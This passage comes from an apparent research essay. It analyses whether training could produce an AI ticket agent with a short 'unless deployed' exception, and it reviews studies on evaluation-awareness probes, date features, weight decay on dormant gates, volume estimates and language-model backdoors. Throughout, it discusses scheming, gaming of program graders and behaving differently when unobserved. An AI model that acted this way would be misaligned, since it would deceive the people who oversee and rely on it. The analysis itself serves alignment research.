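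Urdshals and colleagues tested their measure on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights to increasingly coarse grids until the loss had risen by a fixed amount. Models with a higher estimated λ needed finer grids, and the relation was close to linear across a wide range of training checkpoints. They caution that the λ estimates are sensitive to the estimation settings and probably differ from the true values.

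Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume itself. They find the edge of the region by moving a trained network's weights in random directions until its predictions on a set of inputs have changed by a small, fixed amount. In some directions the predictions never change, so the region extends to infinity. For example, several pixels in one set of digit images are always blank, so the weights attached to them have no effect. To get a finite answer, they measure the region's probability under the distribution used to draw the network's starting weights.

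For a Pythia model with 31 million parameters, the estimated chance of drawing such a network at random is about one in 10 to the power of 360 million. That corresponds to a description length of 1.2 billion bits, or about 39 per parameter. The estimation method tends to underestimate volume, so the true length may be well below this. A method that gives lengths in the billions of bits, with unknown error, cannot detect a 54-bit branch.

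### Behaviour that the data never call for

A network's prequential code length depends only on its predictions on the training data. Two agents that agree on every training ticket therefore get the same length, whatever they do after launch. "Resolve tickets correctly" is as long as "resolve tickets correctly, unless deployed, then close as many as possible". Every other version of the exception also gets this length, including "unless deployed, then greet customers by their first names" and "unless deployed, then refund everyone".

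If dormant behaviour takes no bits to describe, that undermines a simplicity argument against the exception, but it doesn't support one for it. Harmful dormant behaviour would have no shorter a description than harmless dormant behaviour, and neither would be shorter to describe than carrying on as before. Something other than description length has to determine what the agent does after launch.

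Local volume differs because it also depends on how the predictions change when the weights move. Scherlis and Belrose found evidence that it can reflect behaviour that doesn't show in the measured data. They trained one image classifier normally and "poisoned" another by rewarding it for errors on a separate set of images. Both did well on ordinary training images, but the poisoned network had a smaller volume, and therefore a longer description, even when they measured it on training images where the two behaved indistinguishably.

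The poisoned network's training included the images on which it learned to fail, so its bad behaviour was not a dormant branch. That behaviour was probably also entangled with the weights the network used for everything else, whereas a separate neuron that never switches on would not be. For most of training, the poisoned network had the larger volume of the two, and the order reversed only after about 30,000 steps. Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates will eventually help detect backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) and scheming, but they have not tested this.

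Including deployment inputs when measuring volume would take the exception into account. Two agents that behave differently on those inputs can have different volumes, and the one with the exception needs working weights for its switch. But the comparison would predict what training produces only if training favoured volume measured on inputs it never uses. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) partly addresses this by deriving a limit on prediction error that also holds for inputs unlike the training data. However, the result applies to an ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs all settings of the weights at once, and not to gradient descent.

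### Do arguments about programs apply to networks?

*Counting arguments in AI safety* describes a *counting argument* as reasoning that, because there are many more possible Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Some people argue in this way that trained AI systems will probably be schemers, since very many goals would lead a system to scheme. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reject this argument and the related one from simplicity. They object that "simplicity" is ambiguous. In one sense, calling a goal simple only restates that it is likely, as in Carlsmith's murder example. In any other sense, someone has to show that training favours simple goals.

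In the discussion that followed, one of the two argued that reasoning about Turing machines, the idealised computers used to define K, gives no reason to expect anything in particular of neural networks. The same person thought arguments about parameters deserved slightly more attention, but that they didn't work either. Belrose agrees that networks are biased towards functions that are simple in some sense, but "would be shocked" if that sense had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity.

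A commenter replied that the earlier arguments were attempts to judge the complexity of goals relative to a fixed world model, and that they neither treated all goals as equally likely nor relied on an abstract machine. The commenter conceded that this approach assumes a goal slot and requires a guess about how the world model represents things.

Fixing the world model mostly removes the large constants in the invariance theorem. Translating between two languages from scratch may take thousands of bits, but it takes far fewer if the world model already contains the concepts of both. Small constants remain, because "resolose" is still only 78 bits away from the concepts in the world model. So the reply supports the claim that the exception does not need 200,000 bits, but it can't establish that the answer is plus 54 rather than minus 54.

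There is also a formal link between programs and networks. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) shows that Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, could in principle have a training objective that compresses any dataset as well as possible, up to an additive constant, as computing resources grow. Ordinary training uses a different objective, and the new one may be hard to optimise, according to the paper. The additive constant could again be larger than the few bits in dispute.

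Belrose and Pope prefer to start from biases that researchers have found in real networks, such as a bias towards *low-frequency* functions, whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. They argue that this bias counts against scheming, which requires a drastic change of behaviour in response to subtle cues. By this measure, the ticket agent's exception could be complex even if its description is short. The objection is weaker if the network already separates live traffic from test traffic, because it has then turned the subtle cue into a large internal difference, and the switch would respond to that difference. Ordinary tasks also require large changes in response to small cues, such as writing the whole reply in French when one sentence shows that the customer speaks it.

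They also parody the simplicity argument. A network that overfits, they say, could do something very simple outside its training set, such as always giving the same answer, so a preference for simplicity should produce overfitting. But real networks usually generalise. Their examples include a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems.

Including the branch in the description length shows what goes wrong in the parody. A network that adds correctly on those 992 problems and answers 0 everywhere else needs a test for which problems belong to the training set. If the 992 were chosen at random, listing them would take about 18,000 bits, on top of the method for adding. A network that always adds has a much shorter description. But if every training problem were printed in blue and the network already had a feature for colour, the condition in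 "add, unless the problem is not blue, in which case answer 0" would need only a pointer of about 24 bits. The ticket agent's exception has the same form.

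## Do networks already represent "deployed" and "unobserved" in a usable form?

It would take an experiment to find out whether the ticket agent's network already has a feature for "deployed". Researchers have measured something similar, which is whether language models distinguish tests from ordinary use. Their results bear on four claims. The information may be *decodable*, meaning that someone who can see the network's internal values can work out from them whether a prompt is a test. The network may *use* it, so that changing those values changes what the network does. It may be *within reach*, meaning that it is available at the point where the network selects an objective. And it may be *stable*, meaning that it stays accurate when the customers, the products or the date change.

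The argument that the exception is nearly free depends on the information being easy to access and stable. Decodability alone does not make the pointer short. A neuron in the next layer could read whatever a linear probe reads, but its weights would have to specify the direction, which could take up to 16,384 bits by the earlier estimate, unless the network already works with that direction. Evidence that the network uses the information matters because it suggests that the network does already work with that direction. Stability matters because the test must stay negative throughout training, or misfires will count against the exception, and must be positive after launch, or the exception will never apply.

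### Asking the model, then looking inside

The simplest way to find out whether a model can tell tests from real use is to ask it. Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts of conversations from both and asked which were which. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, reports the result as an AUROC of about 0.83 for the leading models and about 0.92 for humans. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

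Asking a model about testing brings up the subject, though, and a model that answers correctly may not have considered it while doing the original task. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked at internal values instead. They built 480 linear probes, using six sets of contrasting examples for each of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and tried them on prompts labelled "testing" or "deployment". The best probe scored 0.829, but its training examples came from the same dataset as those prompts. A probe built from separate examples scored 0.816. By comparison, a random direction scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. They chose the best layer using the same prompts they used for scoring, which probably makes the probes' scores slightly too high.

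*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used the same kind of probe and found a stronger signal in larger models. Size mattered less in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which asked 37 open models to classify chat transcripts. A tenfold increase in parameters added only about 0.07 to the AUROC, while training a model to follow instructions added 0.05 to 0.17. The best model reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans, and 13 of the 37 were not reliably better than chance.

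### A test, or something laid out like one?

Many test prompts are multiple-choice questions in a fixed layout, while real users write loosely, so a probe could score well by detecting the layout. To separate layout from whether a prompt is a test, Devbunova rewrote real chat messages as benchmark questions and took the opening lines of conversations from a test set. The figures below are the percentages of prompts that a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as tests.

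| Probe trained on | Benchmark questions | Conversational test prompts | Real chats | Real chats rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Benchmarks and real chats only | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four kinds | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The first probe had learned the layout. The second did much better, and Devbunova concludes that a probe can detect the context when layout no longer reveals it. This conclusion may be too strong, because all the "real" prompts, rewritten or not, came from one collection of chats. The second probe could have learned to recognise that collection's usual topics.

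Nayan and colleagues ran the same design on their open models, but asked the models instead of probing them. The best AUROC fell to 0.622, and one model that had scored 0.676 on ordinary transcripts dropped to 0.508. When they paraphrased prompts from the dataset that Nguyen and colleagues had used, a probe trained on the original wording stayed at 0.98 or above, even where the model's own answers got much worse. They take this as a sign that the internal distinction survives changes of format. But a paraphrase keeps the topic, so the probe could still be relying on any difference in topic between the two groups of prompts.

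For the ticket agent, a feature for layout is a poor substitute for "deployed". Training tickets and live tickets may arrive through the same form, in which case the feature would have the same value before and after launch. An exception that depended on it would either apply all the time, including during training, or never apply.

### Does the network do anything with the signal?

Researchers can test whether a network uses a direction by adding it to the network's internal values as it runs, a method called *steering*. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layers 4, 9 and 15 together. Steering towards "evaluation" raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded by 7.5 percentage points, while steering towards "deployment" surprisingly lowered it by the same amount. Random directions had no such effect. Steering a single layer in three other models barely changed their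 ability to recognise tests.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. They derived a probe direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in wording such as "a real user" and "an AI evaluator", then tested it on real chats and on questions from an honesty benchmark. In every model, the best layer scored above 0.7, better than random directions. When they steered four of the models along this direction, the models remarked more often that they were being tested, and their scores for this rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

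Without steering, the probe's reading of a prompt barely predicted whether the model would make such a remark, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.19. So the direction can influence what a model writes, but it does not seem to be what normally determines whether the model makes these remarks. Nguyen and colleagues had a similar result when they instructed their model to do badly on a set of questions. Steering along the probe's direction restored less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt restored 83%. The model evidently responded to the sentence, though perhaps through some other direction.

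The signal's depth in the network is more encouraging for the first thesis. Nguyen and colleagues found their best probes at layers 23 and 24 of 80, and in Nayan and colleagues' models the best layer was typically just before the middle of the network. That leaves many later layers that could use the signal. But in one of Heidari and colleagues' models, the signal at the end of the prompt scored about 0.8 in the first few layers and then fell to roughly chance, although averaging over the whole prompt recovered some of it in the middle layers. The best depth also shifts with model size, according to *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026). None of these experiments located where a model chooses between objectives, so an early signal shows only that the information could arrive in time for that choice.

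### One feature or many cues?

If "deployed" were a single feature, different measures of it should correlate. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures across their models, including recognition of test transcripts, the strength of the internal signal and resistance to changes of wording. Only one of the 15 pairs of measures was significantly correlated. Models that recognised tests well were less affected by how a harmful request was framed, but recognition had no clear relation to the strength of the internal signal.

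In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to put the sign § in its answer whenever it takes a prompt for a test. This labels each prompt without asking the model, which would raise the subject. When nothing in the prompt said whether it was a test, the model marked 99.7% of the questions in MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam. It marked 14.8% of real chats but only 5.0% of the prompts in HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. When the prompt stated that this was an evaluation, the figure for HarmBench rose to 94.3%.

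So this model could apply a concept of evaluation when told that it was being evaluated, but without being told, it mostly recognised exam questions. The sign is an imperfect label, because the model almost never produced it on a test involving simulated office work, even when told that it was being evaluated. Donnelly and colleagues also checked whether ten linear probes and two other kinds of tool could predict the sign from the model's internal values, and none did so reliably. They had built the tools on the model before this training, and the training may have moved the signal.

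A "deployed" feature assembled from such cues would take more bits than a pointer. In the earlier estimate, a detector that combined three clues took 96 bits instead of 24, which is still short. Accuracy is the bigger problem. If a feature's values for training and deployment inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.83 means that the curves' centres are only 1.35 standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between them would misclassify a quarter of the inputs. To keep misfires below one in 93,000, the limit we found for a million training decisions, the threshold must be 4.25 standard deviations above the training average. Only about 0.2% of deployment inputs would pass it, compared with about 9% at an AUROC of 0.98.

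These figures are for individual prompts. An agent that handles a thousand tickets in one session could become far more certain by combining weak clues, provided they don't all repeat the same information. Leading models may also recognise tests better than the open models in most of these studies, though what they say is an unreliable guide to what they recognise. Donnelly and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute comparison in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, while unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Forkast reports a similar fall in such remarks between two OpenAI models, from 43% to 16%, which the evaluator, Apollo Research, declined to interpret as a fall in awareness. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, reports that such remarks are significantly more common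 than in earlier models.

Internal evidence for the leading models is scarcer. According to remio's *Claude Mythos Suspected It Was Being Tested in 29% of Sessions*, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Mythos Preview thought it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, including some in which the model did not write this. The other 71% showed no such signs, and the figure doesn't measure how often they appear in real use.

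### Later than the training data

The date-based test suggested earlier would require the network to represent that something falls after its training data.

In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found a feature of roughly this kind. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts in turn, each about different people identified by made-up names. They then asked new questions about those people and averaged the network's internal values for each set. The six averages lay along a line in the order of training. A probe could tell people in the first set from people in the last with about 90% accuracy, including people who weren't in the probe's own training data. Names that weren't in the network's training data lay on the same line, beyond the first set.

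For the ticket agent, a product released after training would count as "never seen", but so would a new customer's surname on any training ticket or news that the trainers had invented. A condition that relied on this feature alone would constantly misfire.

Models seem to hold more than one version of the present date. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models fragments such as "In 2027 there" and checked whether the next word was more likely to be "was" or "will". On average across 13 models, the year at which the tense switched was within 0.85 years of the end of the training data. When asked directly for the current year, pretrained models gave scattered answers, and a consistent answer appeared only after training on instructions. When the prompt stated a different year, a small model trained with such prompts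 adopted it in 94.6% of direct answers but in only 1.7% of the tense tests.

The tense mechanism is the clearest case here of a feature that a network both represents and uses. In a 7-billion-parameter model, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction, readable from layer 4 to layer 22, that controls verb tense. When they replaced its value with the value for another year, the verb changed tense to match. This direction encodes whether a year mentioned in the text is past or future relative to the training data, not whether today's date is. For the direct question about today's date, they found no consistent mechanism, because the parts of the network that mattered changed with the wording.

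To use a condition such as "it is now later than my training data", a network would therefore have to compare a date in the prompt with a boundary that it holds in another form. That boundary is blurred, since *LLMLagBench* (2025) finds that models often have several partial cut-offs from different phases of training. A simpler condition, such as "the prompt gives a year after 2026", does not depend on the boundary. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes small models trained to behave differently depending on a year in the prompt.

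Features with promising labels can also have no useful effect. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Forecasting With LLMs*, looked for features in Gemma 3 27B that distinguish forecasts using only information available at the time from forecasts that draw on later knowledge. They kept five candidates, with labels such as "years and dates". Strengthening one made the model better at ignoring events after a stated date, but changing the other four had no useful effect.

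### Is "unobserved" a feature at all?

Being deployed is different from being unobserved. OpenAI states in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that it monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers run the model with tools. A ticket agent in the same position would be both deployed and observed. An agent could also be unobserved during training, since a company might run thousands of training tickets whose full transcripts nobody reads.

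The experiments above compare tests with ordinary use, but none of them varies whether anyone is watching. The dataset Nguyen and colleagues used has "oversight" in its name, but its labels separate testing from deployment. So it is still unknown whether any model has a feature for "unobserved". There is some reason to doubt it, because exam questions are recognizable, but a message that someone will read later looks the same as one that nobody will read.

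An agent could still work out whether anyone will check its work from what it knows about logs, staffing and the company's habits. The condition would then be a short instruction to find out, such as "if nobody will check this". With three pointers, this instruction takes 82 bits in our code, against 24 for a ready-made feature. The extra computation matters more. If a routine ticket takes 20 steps of reasoning and the enquiry takes 10, the agent uses 50% more steps on every such ticket, including all those in training, where the answer never changes what it does. It could avoid most of this by storing its conclusion and reusing it, but the conclusion goes out of date when the company changes its monitoring.

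Reasoning may not help much with the simpler question either. Nayan and colleagues compared Qwen models with thinking mode on and off and found no reliable difference in how well they recognised test transcripts. The models were fairly small, and none had a particular incentive to answer correctly.

### A value that never changes

Ticket training alone doesn't reward the network for detecting deployment, because none of that training happens in deployment. The usual reply is that the network learns the feature in pretraining, from text that includes exams, conversations, and descriptions of AI systems before and after launch. Heidari and colleagues tested part of this on Olmo, a family of models whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. The pretrained versions already separated test prompts from real chats. Training on example answers sharpened the separation and changed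 its direction somewhat, and later stages barely changed it.

A feature can also persist after it stops being useful. After their six stages, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained their model for another 30 passes over all the data mixed together, so nothing rewarded it for keeping track of the order. Accuracy at telling first-stage data from last-stage data fell from over 90% to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. Their explanation is that gradient descent puts little pressure on the model to drop a harmless distinction. But a decline that large would make the feature far too unreliable for a deployment test that must almost never misfire.

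A network learns a general concept of testing and deployment from pretraining. To tell which of the two it is in, it also needs inputs that differ between them. Hubinger and Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, disagreed in an online discussion about whether trainers could eliminate all such differences.

Kosoy proposed training a predictor entirely in artificial environments drawn at random from a broad prior, and assumed that the real world could be treated as one more draw from it. Training and deployment inputs then have the same distribution, so any test the network computes comes out true equally often in both. A test that is true in 5% of deployments would also come out true, wrongly, in 5% of training runs. Even for rare failures, the chance that deployment is the only one of n + 1 interchangeable runs to go wrong is at most 1/(n + 1). Kosoy conceded that enough runs to rely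 on this would be prohibitively expensive, though not exponentially so.

Hubinger replied that machine learning never looks like this in practice. A competitive system will have read text from the internet, from which it can infer the year, whether anyone has factored RSA-2048, and how strong the checks on it are. Kosoy pointed out that the proposal gave the predictor no such text. Hubinger did not believe that artificial data alone could produce a system able to get things done in the world, and expected the effects of later training on real data to outweigh those of the artificial data. Kosoy answered that Hubinger was then really objecting to the assumption that the world is sampled from the training prior. Hubinger agreed that this assumption was the problem and doubted that it could hold in practice.

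Both are right about their own case. If the training and deployment distributions are identical, no feature can tell them apart, however rich the world model. Today's language models are trained on internet text, and the experiments on tense show that they learn roughly when their data ends. But the difference between the distributions may be small. The share of deployment inputs on which a test comes out true can exceed its misfire rate by at most the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never overlap. Suppose the company strips the dates from its tickets and trains on recent real ones, so that only one live ticket in a hundred mentions something no training ticket could contain, and the rest are indistinguishable from training tickets. A test that never misfires can then recognise deployment on at most that one ticket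 in a hundred, unless the agent remembers seeing one when later tickets arrive.

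## Does gradient descent build and keep a branch because it is short?

Even if the ticket agent's network has a reliable feature for "deployed", so that the whole exception takes only 54 bits, training still has to connect that feature to objective B. A network may learn a short branch quickly from data that reward it, but that does not mean training would produce the same branch when the reward is the same with or without it, as it is for the ticket agent. Most experiments on small changes to networks test only changes that the training data reward.

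### Are short solutions easier to find?

Gradient descent changes the weights to reduce the training loss, and a shorter description does not reduce the loss by itself. A shorter solution frees parameters, but we have seen that freeing 54 of them has almost no benefit. Another possibility is that many more settings of the weights give simple functions than complicated ones, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple one. Carlsmith notes that training would then lean towards simplicity even before it optimises for reward. Scherlis and Belrose set out to test a general form of this idea, the *volume hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, the relative volumes of different regions of weight space are the main influence, apart from the loss, on which networks gradient descent produces.

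Early evidence came from comparing trained networks with random ones. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle-Pérez and colleagues estimated how likely a network with random weights is to compute a particular function, given that it makes no training errors. Two variants of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope of the loss from a few examples at a time, found functions with probabilities similar to these estimates.

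Mingard and colleagues took this further in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). Of all the ways to sort 100 test images into two classes, more than half get between 47 and 53 images wrong, and only about one in 10²⁵ gets three or fewer wrong. Randomly sampling networks that fit the training data strongly favours accurate functions, which also tend to be simple, and SGD found all the functions that this sampling made likely. Mingard and colleagues could not measure how often SGD finds the unlikely functions, so they only conjecture that the same exponential pattern holds for them. A probability of 2^(−54) is also far too small to check by repeating training runs.

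Later experiments gave conflicting results on how well random sampling imitates training. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random weights until a network fitted up to 32 examples, and these networks did worse on new data than trained ones. Another group, using larger training sets, found that typical random solutions did about as well as trained ones. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested training sets of sizes in between. They used small image classifiers whose weights are all +1 or −1, and estimated the accuracy of a typical random solution with a method from statistical physics that doesn't require finding one by repeated random draws.

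| Training images of digits | Typical random solution | Gradient descent | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |

These figures are for one architecture. In all six combinations of architecture and image set, the gap was smaller with 600 images than with 30, although it sometimes widened between 300 and 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's own bias matters most when data are scarce. They also report that *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), a later paper by Mingard's group, found that a function's probability can fall roughly exponentially with its complexity, but that this bias towards simple functions weakens in networks set up to behave more chaotically.

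The ticket agent has plenty of data about ordinary tickets and none about tickets after launch. If Pakman and colleagues' pattern extends to this case, random sampling is least reliable as a guide to how the agent behaves after launch, which is the behaviour in dispute. That is a long extrapolation, because their test images came from the same source as the training images.

### Does the route matter more?

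In a 2022 post, Hubinger distinguishes two ways training could work. With *low path dependence*, similar training runs end in essentially the same solution. With *high path dependence*, they can end in very different solutions, and the order in which a network learns things matters.

Hubinger gives evidence for both low and high path dependence. Networks trained on arithmetic sometimes do badly for a long time and then converge on the exact algorithm, which suggests that the early steps didn't matter. Mingard's comparisons also support low path dependence. But copies of the language model BERT that researchers fine-tuned on the same data sometimes performed very differently on other tests, and reinforcement learning runs with identical settings can succeed or fail. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both possible, as well as a range of cases in between.

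If path dependence is low, the 54 bits could make training less likely to produce the exception, as a simplicity prior suggests. For high path dependence, Hubinger considers how many changes a solution requires and how much each improves performance. Adding an exception to an agent that already pursues A doesn't improve performance, so training does not favor even the first change.

But the agent might learn B first. Early in training, closing many tickets could earn a good reward because most of the closed tickets are resolved. When the graders start to mark down the unresolved ones, training can replace B with A everywhere, or it can suppress B only in the situations where B loses reward. Either change fixes the agent's behaviour in training, but the second leaves B in place elsewhere. Hubinger's account of deception has a similar step. According to a commenter's summary, a network's early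 goals "crystallize" once they no longer affect its performance.

In this story, the finished agent still has a longer objective than one that simply pursues A. Training produces that objective because B was already present, so its description length may be a poor guide to how likely training is to take this route.

### A branch that never runs

To see what happens to an exception once it exists, we can follow a single neuron that carries it. Let h be the values in one layer and let the neuron compute

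g = max(0, w · h − θ),

where the weights w read the "deployed" feature and θ is a threshold. The neuron then adds g · v to a later layer, and v pushes the agent towards closing tickets. The neuron is a gate that opens when the evidence for deployment exceeds θ.

If the gate is closed on every training ticket, g is always 0. Small changes to w, θ or v then leave the agent's replies unchanged, so the gradient for all of them is zero, and training neither corrects an existing branch nor builds a new one. A spare neuron that stays closed keeps its initial random weights, which are very unlikely to form the right connection. By our earlier formula, matching a given direction among 4,096 dimensions with a cosine of only 0.1 takes about 30 bits. A useful gate has to match one direction for reading and another for writing, so roughly one random neuron in 2⁶⁰ would work. Even with a million spare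 neurons, the chance of finding one is about one in a trillion.

Some networks use smooth gates that never close completely. A logistic gate with an input of −10 lets through about 0.005% of the signal. If that leak makes the agent slightly more likely to close tickets unread, gradient descent corrects it, but only very weakly. If the gate misfires and opens during training, the correction is much larger.

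Many training procedures also use *weight decay*, which shrinks the weights by a small fraction at every step. If the fraction is 10⁻⁵, a weight that receives no gradient keeps (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ of its size after n steps, or about e^(−n/100,000). The branch's effect shrinks faster because it depends on the product of the reading and writing weights.

| Training steps | Share of each weight left | Share of the branch's effect left |
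|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 99% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 82% |
| 100,000 | 37% | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 2 billionths |

These figures are calculated, not measured in a real network. The last column assumes that the threshold shrinks along with the weights, so the gate still opens for the same inputs. If the procedure exempts thresholds from decay, the gate stops opening once the signal falls below the threshold, which takes about 69,000 steps for a signal of 20 and a threshold of 10.

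Weights that the network uses for other tasks do not fade like this, because the gradient restores them when their decay hurts performance. The weights that recognise deployment survive if they help the network predict its surroundings, and so does the ability to close a ticket. A branch built from represented features therefore consists mostly of parts that last. Only the exception uses the link between those parts, so decay can remove it. A shorter branch has fewer weights that serve only the exception, but each of them still fades at the same rate.

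Sharing the neuron with an active task protects only part of the link. Suppose the neuron also activates on spam, which the agent should close unread. The gradient then maintains the neuron's writing weights. But the gradient on a reading weight scales with the value of the feature it reads, and "deployed" is 0 on every training ticket. The connection from "deployed" therefore still fades, unless its direction overlaps with an active feature's.

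A short training run would leave nearly all of the branch in place. Barzdukas and colleagues cite the earlier *Sleeper Agents* experiments, in which researchers trained bad behaviour into language models. The behaviour persisted through later reinforcement learning when the training prompts did not include its trigger phrase. A closed gate and mild weight decay would give the same result, but the experiments do not show that they caused it.

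### Cheap when the data reward it

An exception might not need its own gate. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) wanted Gemma 3 12B, an open language model, to choose risky options when a trigger appeared in the prompt and safe options otherwise. Instead of retraining the model's weights, they trained one vector and added it to the output of part of one layer, at the last token before the answer. They used the same vector whether or not the trigger was present. The model's accuracy on new examples of the same kind was about 1.0.

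A constant addition can't contain the condition on its own. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model's attention supplied it. In an attention layer, each position in the text forms a *query* and compares it with a *key* from every position it can see. It then copies information, called a *value*, mostly from the positions whose keys match best. If the added vector changes the last position's query from q to q + Δq, its match with the key kⱼ at position j changes by

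Δq · kⱼ.

The change Δq could favour keys like the trigger's. The last position would then attend to the trigger when it is present and copy in a value that pushes towards risk. Without the trigger, no position has such a key, so the same vector would do little.

To test this, Wang and colleagues restored the original model's queries at the last position while leaving the vector in place. When they did so in every layer, the trigger no longer worked. They call this preliminary evidence. It shows that the altered queries were necessary, but not that the copied value worked as they suggest.

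Wang and colleagues also tested whether the model could report that it had a backdoor. It did poorly, with lower accuracy than the original model. A conventional fine-tuning adapter, a small set of trainable additions to the weights, also failed. Both methods had worked on unseen trigger examples, so they do not attribute these failures to overfitting. The ticket agent might likewise have a working exception that it could not describe.

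Self-report has worked better for unconditional behaviour. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used the smallest standard kind of adapter, in a single layer, to train models to take risks or write insecure code regardless of context. The models then described themselves accurately in 100% of answers about risk and 85% of answers about code. A single vector reproduced nearly all of this. The study used different models from Wang and colleagues, so the condition may not explain the whole difference.

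These results support the idea that a conditional behaviour can need very little new machinery. However, Wang and colleagues' training data included examples with and without the trigger, so the vector reduced the loss by separating them. The trigger also appeared in the text, whereas a model might have to infer "deployed" from many clues. Finally, they trained the vector without weight decay. In later training without the trigger, the part of the vector that matches only the trigger's key would not affect the answers, so it would receive no gradient, and weight decay would shrink it like the weights of a closed gate.

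The 13-number experiment described earlier also depended on a reward for the change. With 120 numbers, Morris and colleagues raised accuracy on school-level maths problems to 95%. They point out that with a right-or-wrong reward, k attempts at a problem provide at most k bits of useful information. Their run used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the set, so the rewards provided at most 90,000 bits, far more than 54 bits. A similar run on support tickets could provide as much information without providing any about what to do after launch.

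Training sometimes rewards a branch by accident. Suppose people grade some tickets, while a program grades the rest by counting how many the agent closes. An agent that can tell which grader applies gets the most reward by correctly resolving the tickets people grade and closing the others without reading them. Marty and colleagues would expect the agent to learn this once it has seen enough tickets for the extra reward to outweigh the branch's length. The theory predicted a sudden switch, but the networks in their digit experiments changed over gradually.

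That branch would be active throughout training, so the gradient would build and maintain it. If no person graded tickets after launch, the agent might close all of them unread. A developer could find and remove this branch by testing the agent on program-graded tickets, but could not do the same for a branch whose condition holds only after launch.

### What networks learn when the data fit both rules

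Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, studied tasks with two possible rules. A *target* feature always gave the right answer, and a *shortcut* feature usually accompanied it. In the basic training set, each example had both features or neither, so the two rules fitted equally well. They then added examples that had only the shortcut, which were evidence against the shortcut rule.

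The paper measured how easy each feature was to extract by the length of a prequential code for its labels. The first experiment trained a small network on sequences of ten numbers, with "contains a 2" as the shortcut. When the target was "contains a 1", the target and the shortcut were about equally easy to extract, and the network dropped the shortcut once 0.1% of the examples contradicted it. When the target was "the first number equals the last", its code was about a thousand times as long as the shortcut's, and the network kept making mistakes even with strong evidence against the shortcut.

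Lovering and colleagues repeated the test on grammar tasks with 20 pairs of features. In four pretrained language models, they found correlations of 0.57 to 0.83 between how easy the target was relative to the shortcut and how well the model did. The correlation was 0.14 in an older kind of network that had pretrained word representations but no pretrained language model. When the target was easy enough, the pretrained models used it even though nothing in the training data favoured it over the shortcut. Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown the relationship to be causal. A follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), reports the same kind of bias in reward-based training.

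So ease of use can affect which feature a network relies on when more than one would fit the training data. But both of Lovering and colleagues' features predicted the answer in training, so a network could reduce its loss by using either. "Deployed" has the same value on every ticket and predicts nothing about the reward, so using it wouldn't increase the reward, however easy it is to read.

A feature that is constantly *on* is different. Suppose the agent's tendency to resolve a ticket rather than close it unread is

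b + w · c,

where b is a fixed offset and c is a feature for "in training", equal to 1 on every training ticket. Only the sum b + w affects the reward. If both start at 0 and the sum has to reach 10, gradient descent raises them at the same rate and stops at 5 each. After launch, c becomes 0 and the tendency drops to 5. Training has made half of the good behaviour depend on a condition that the data gave it no reason to use.

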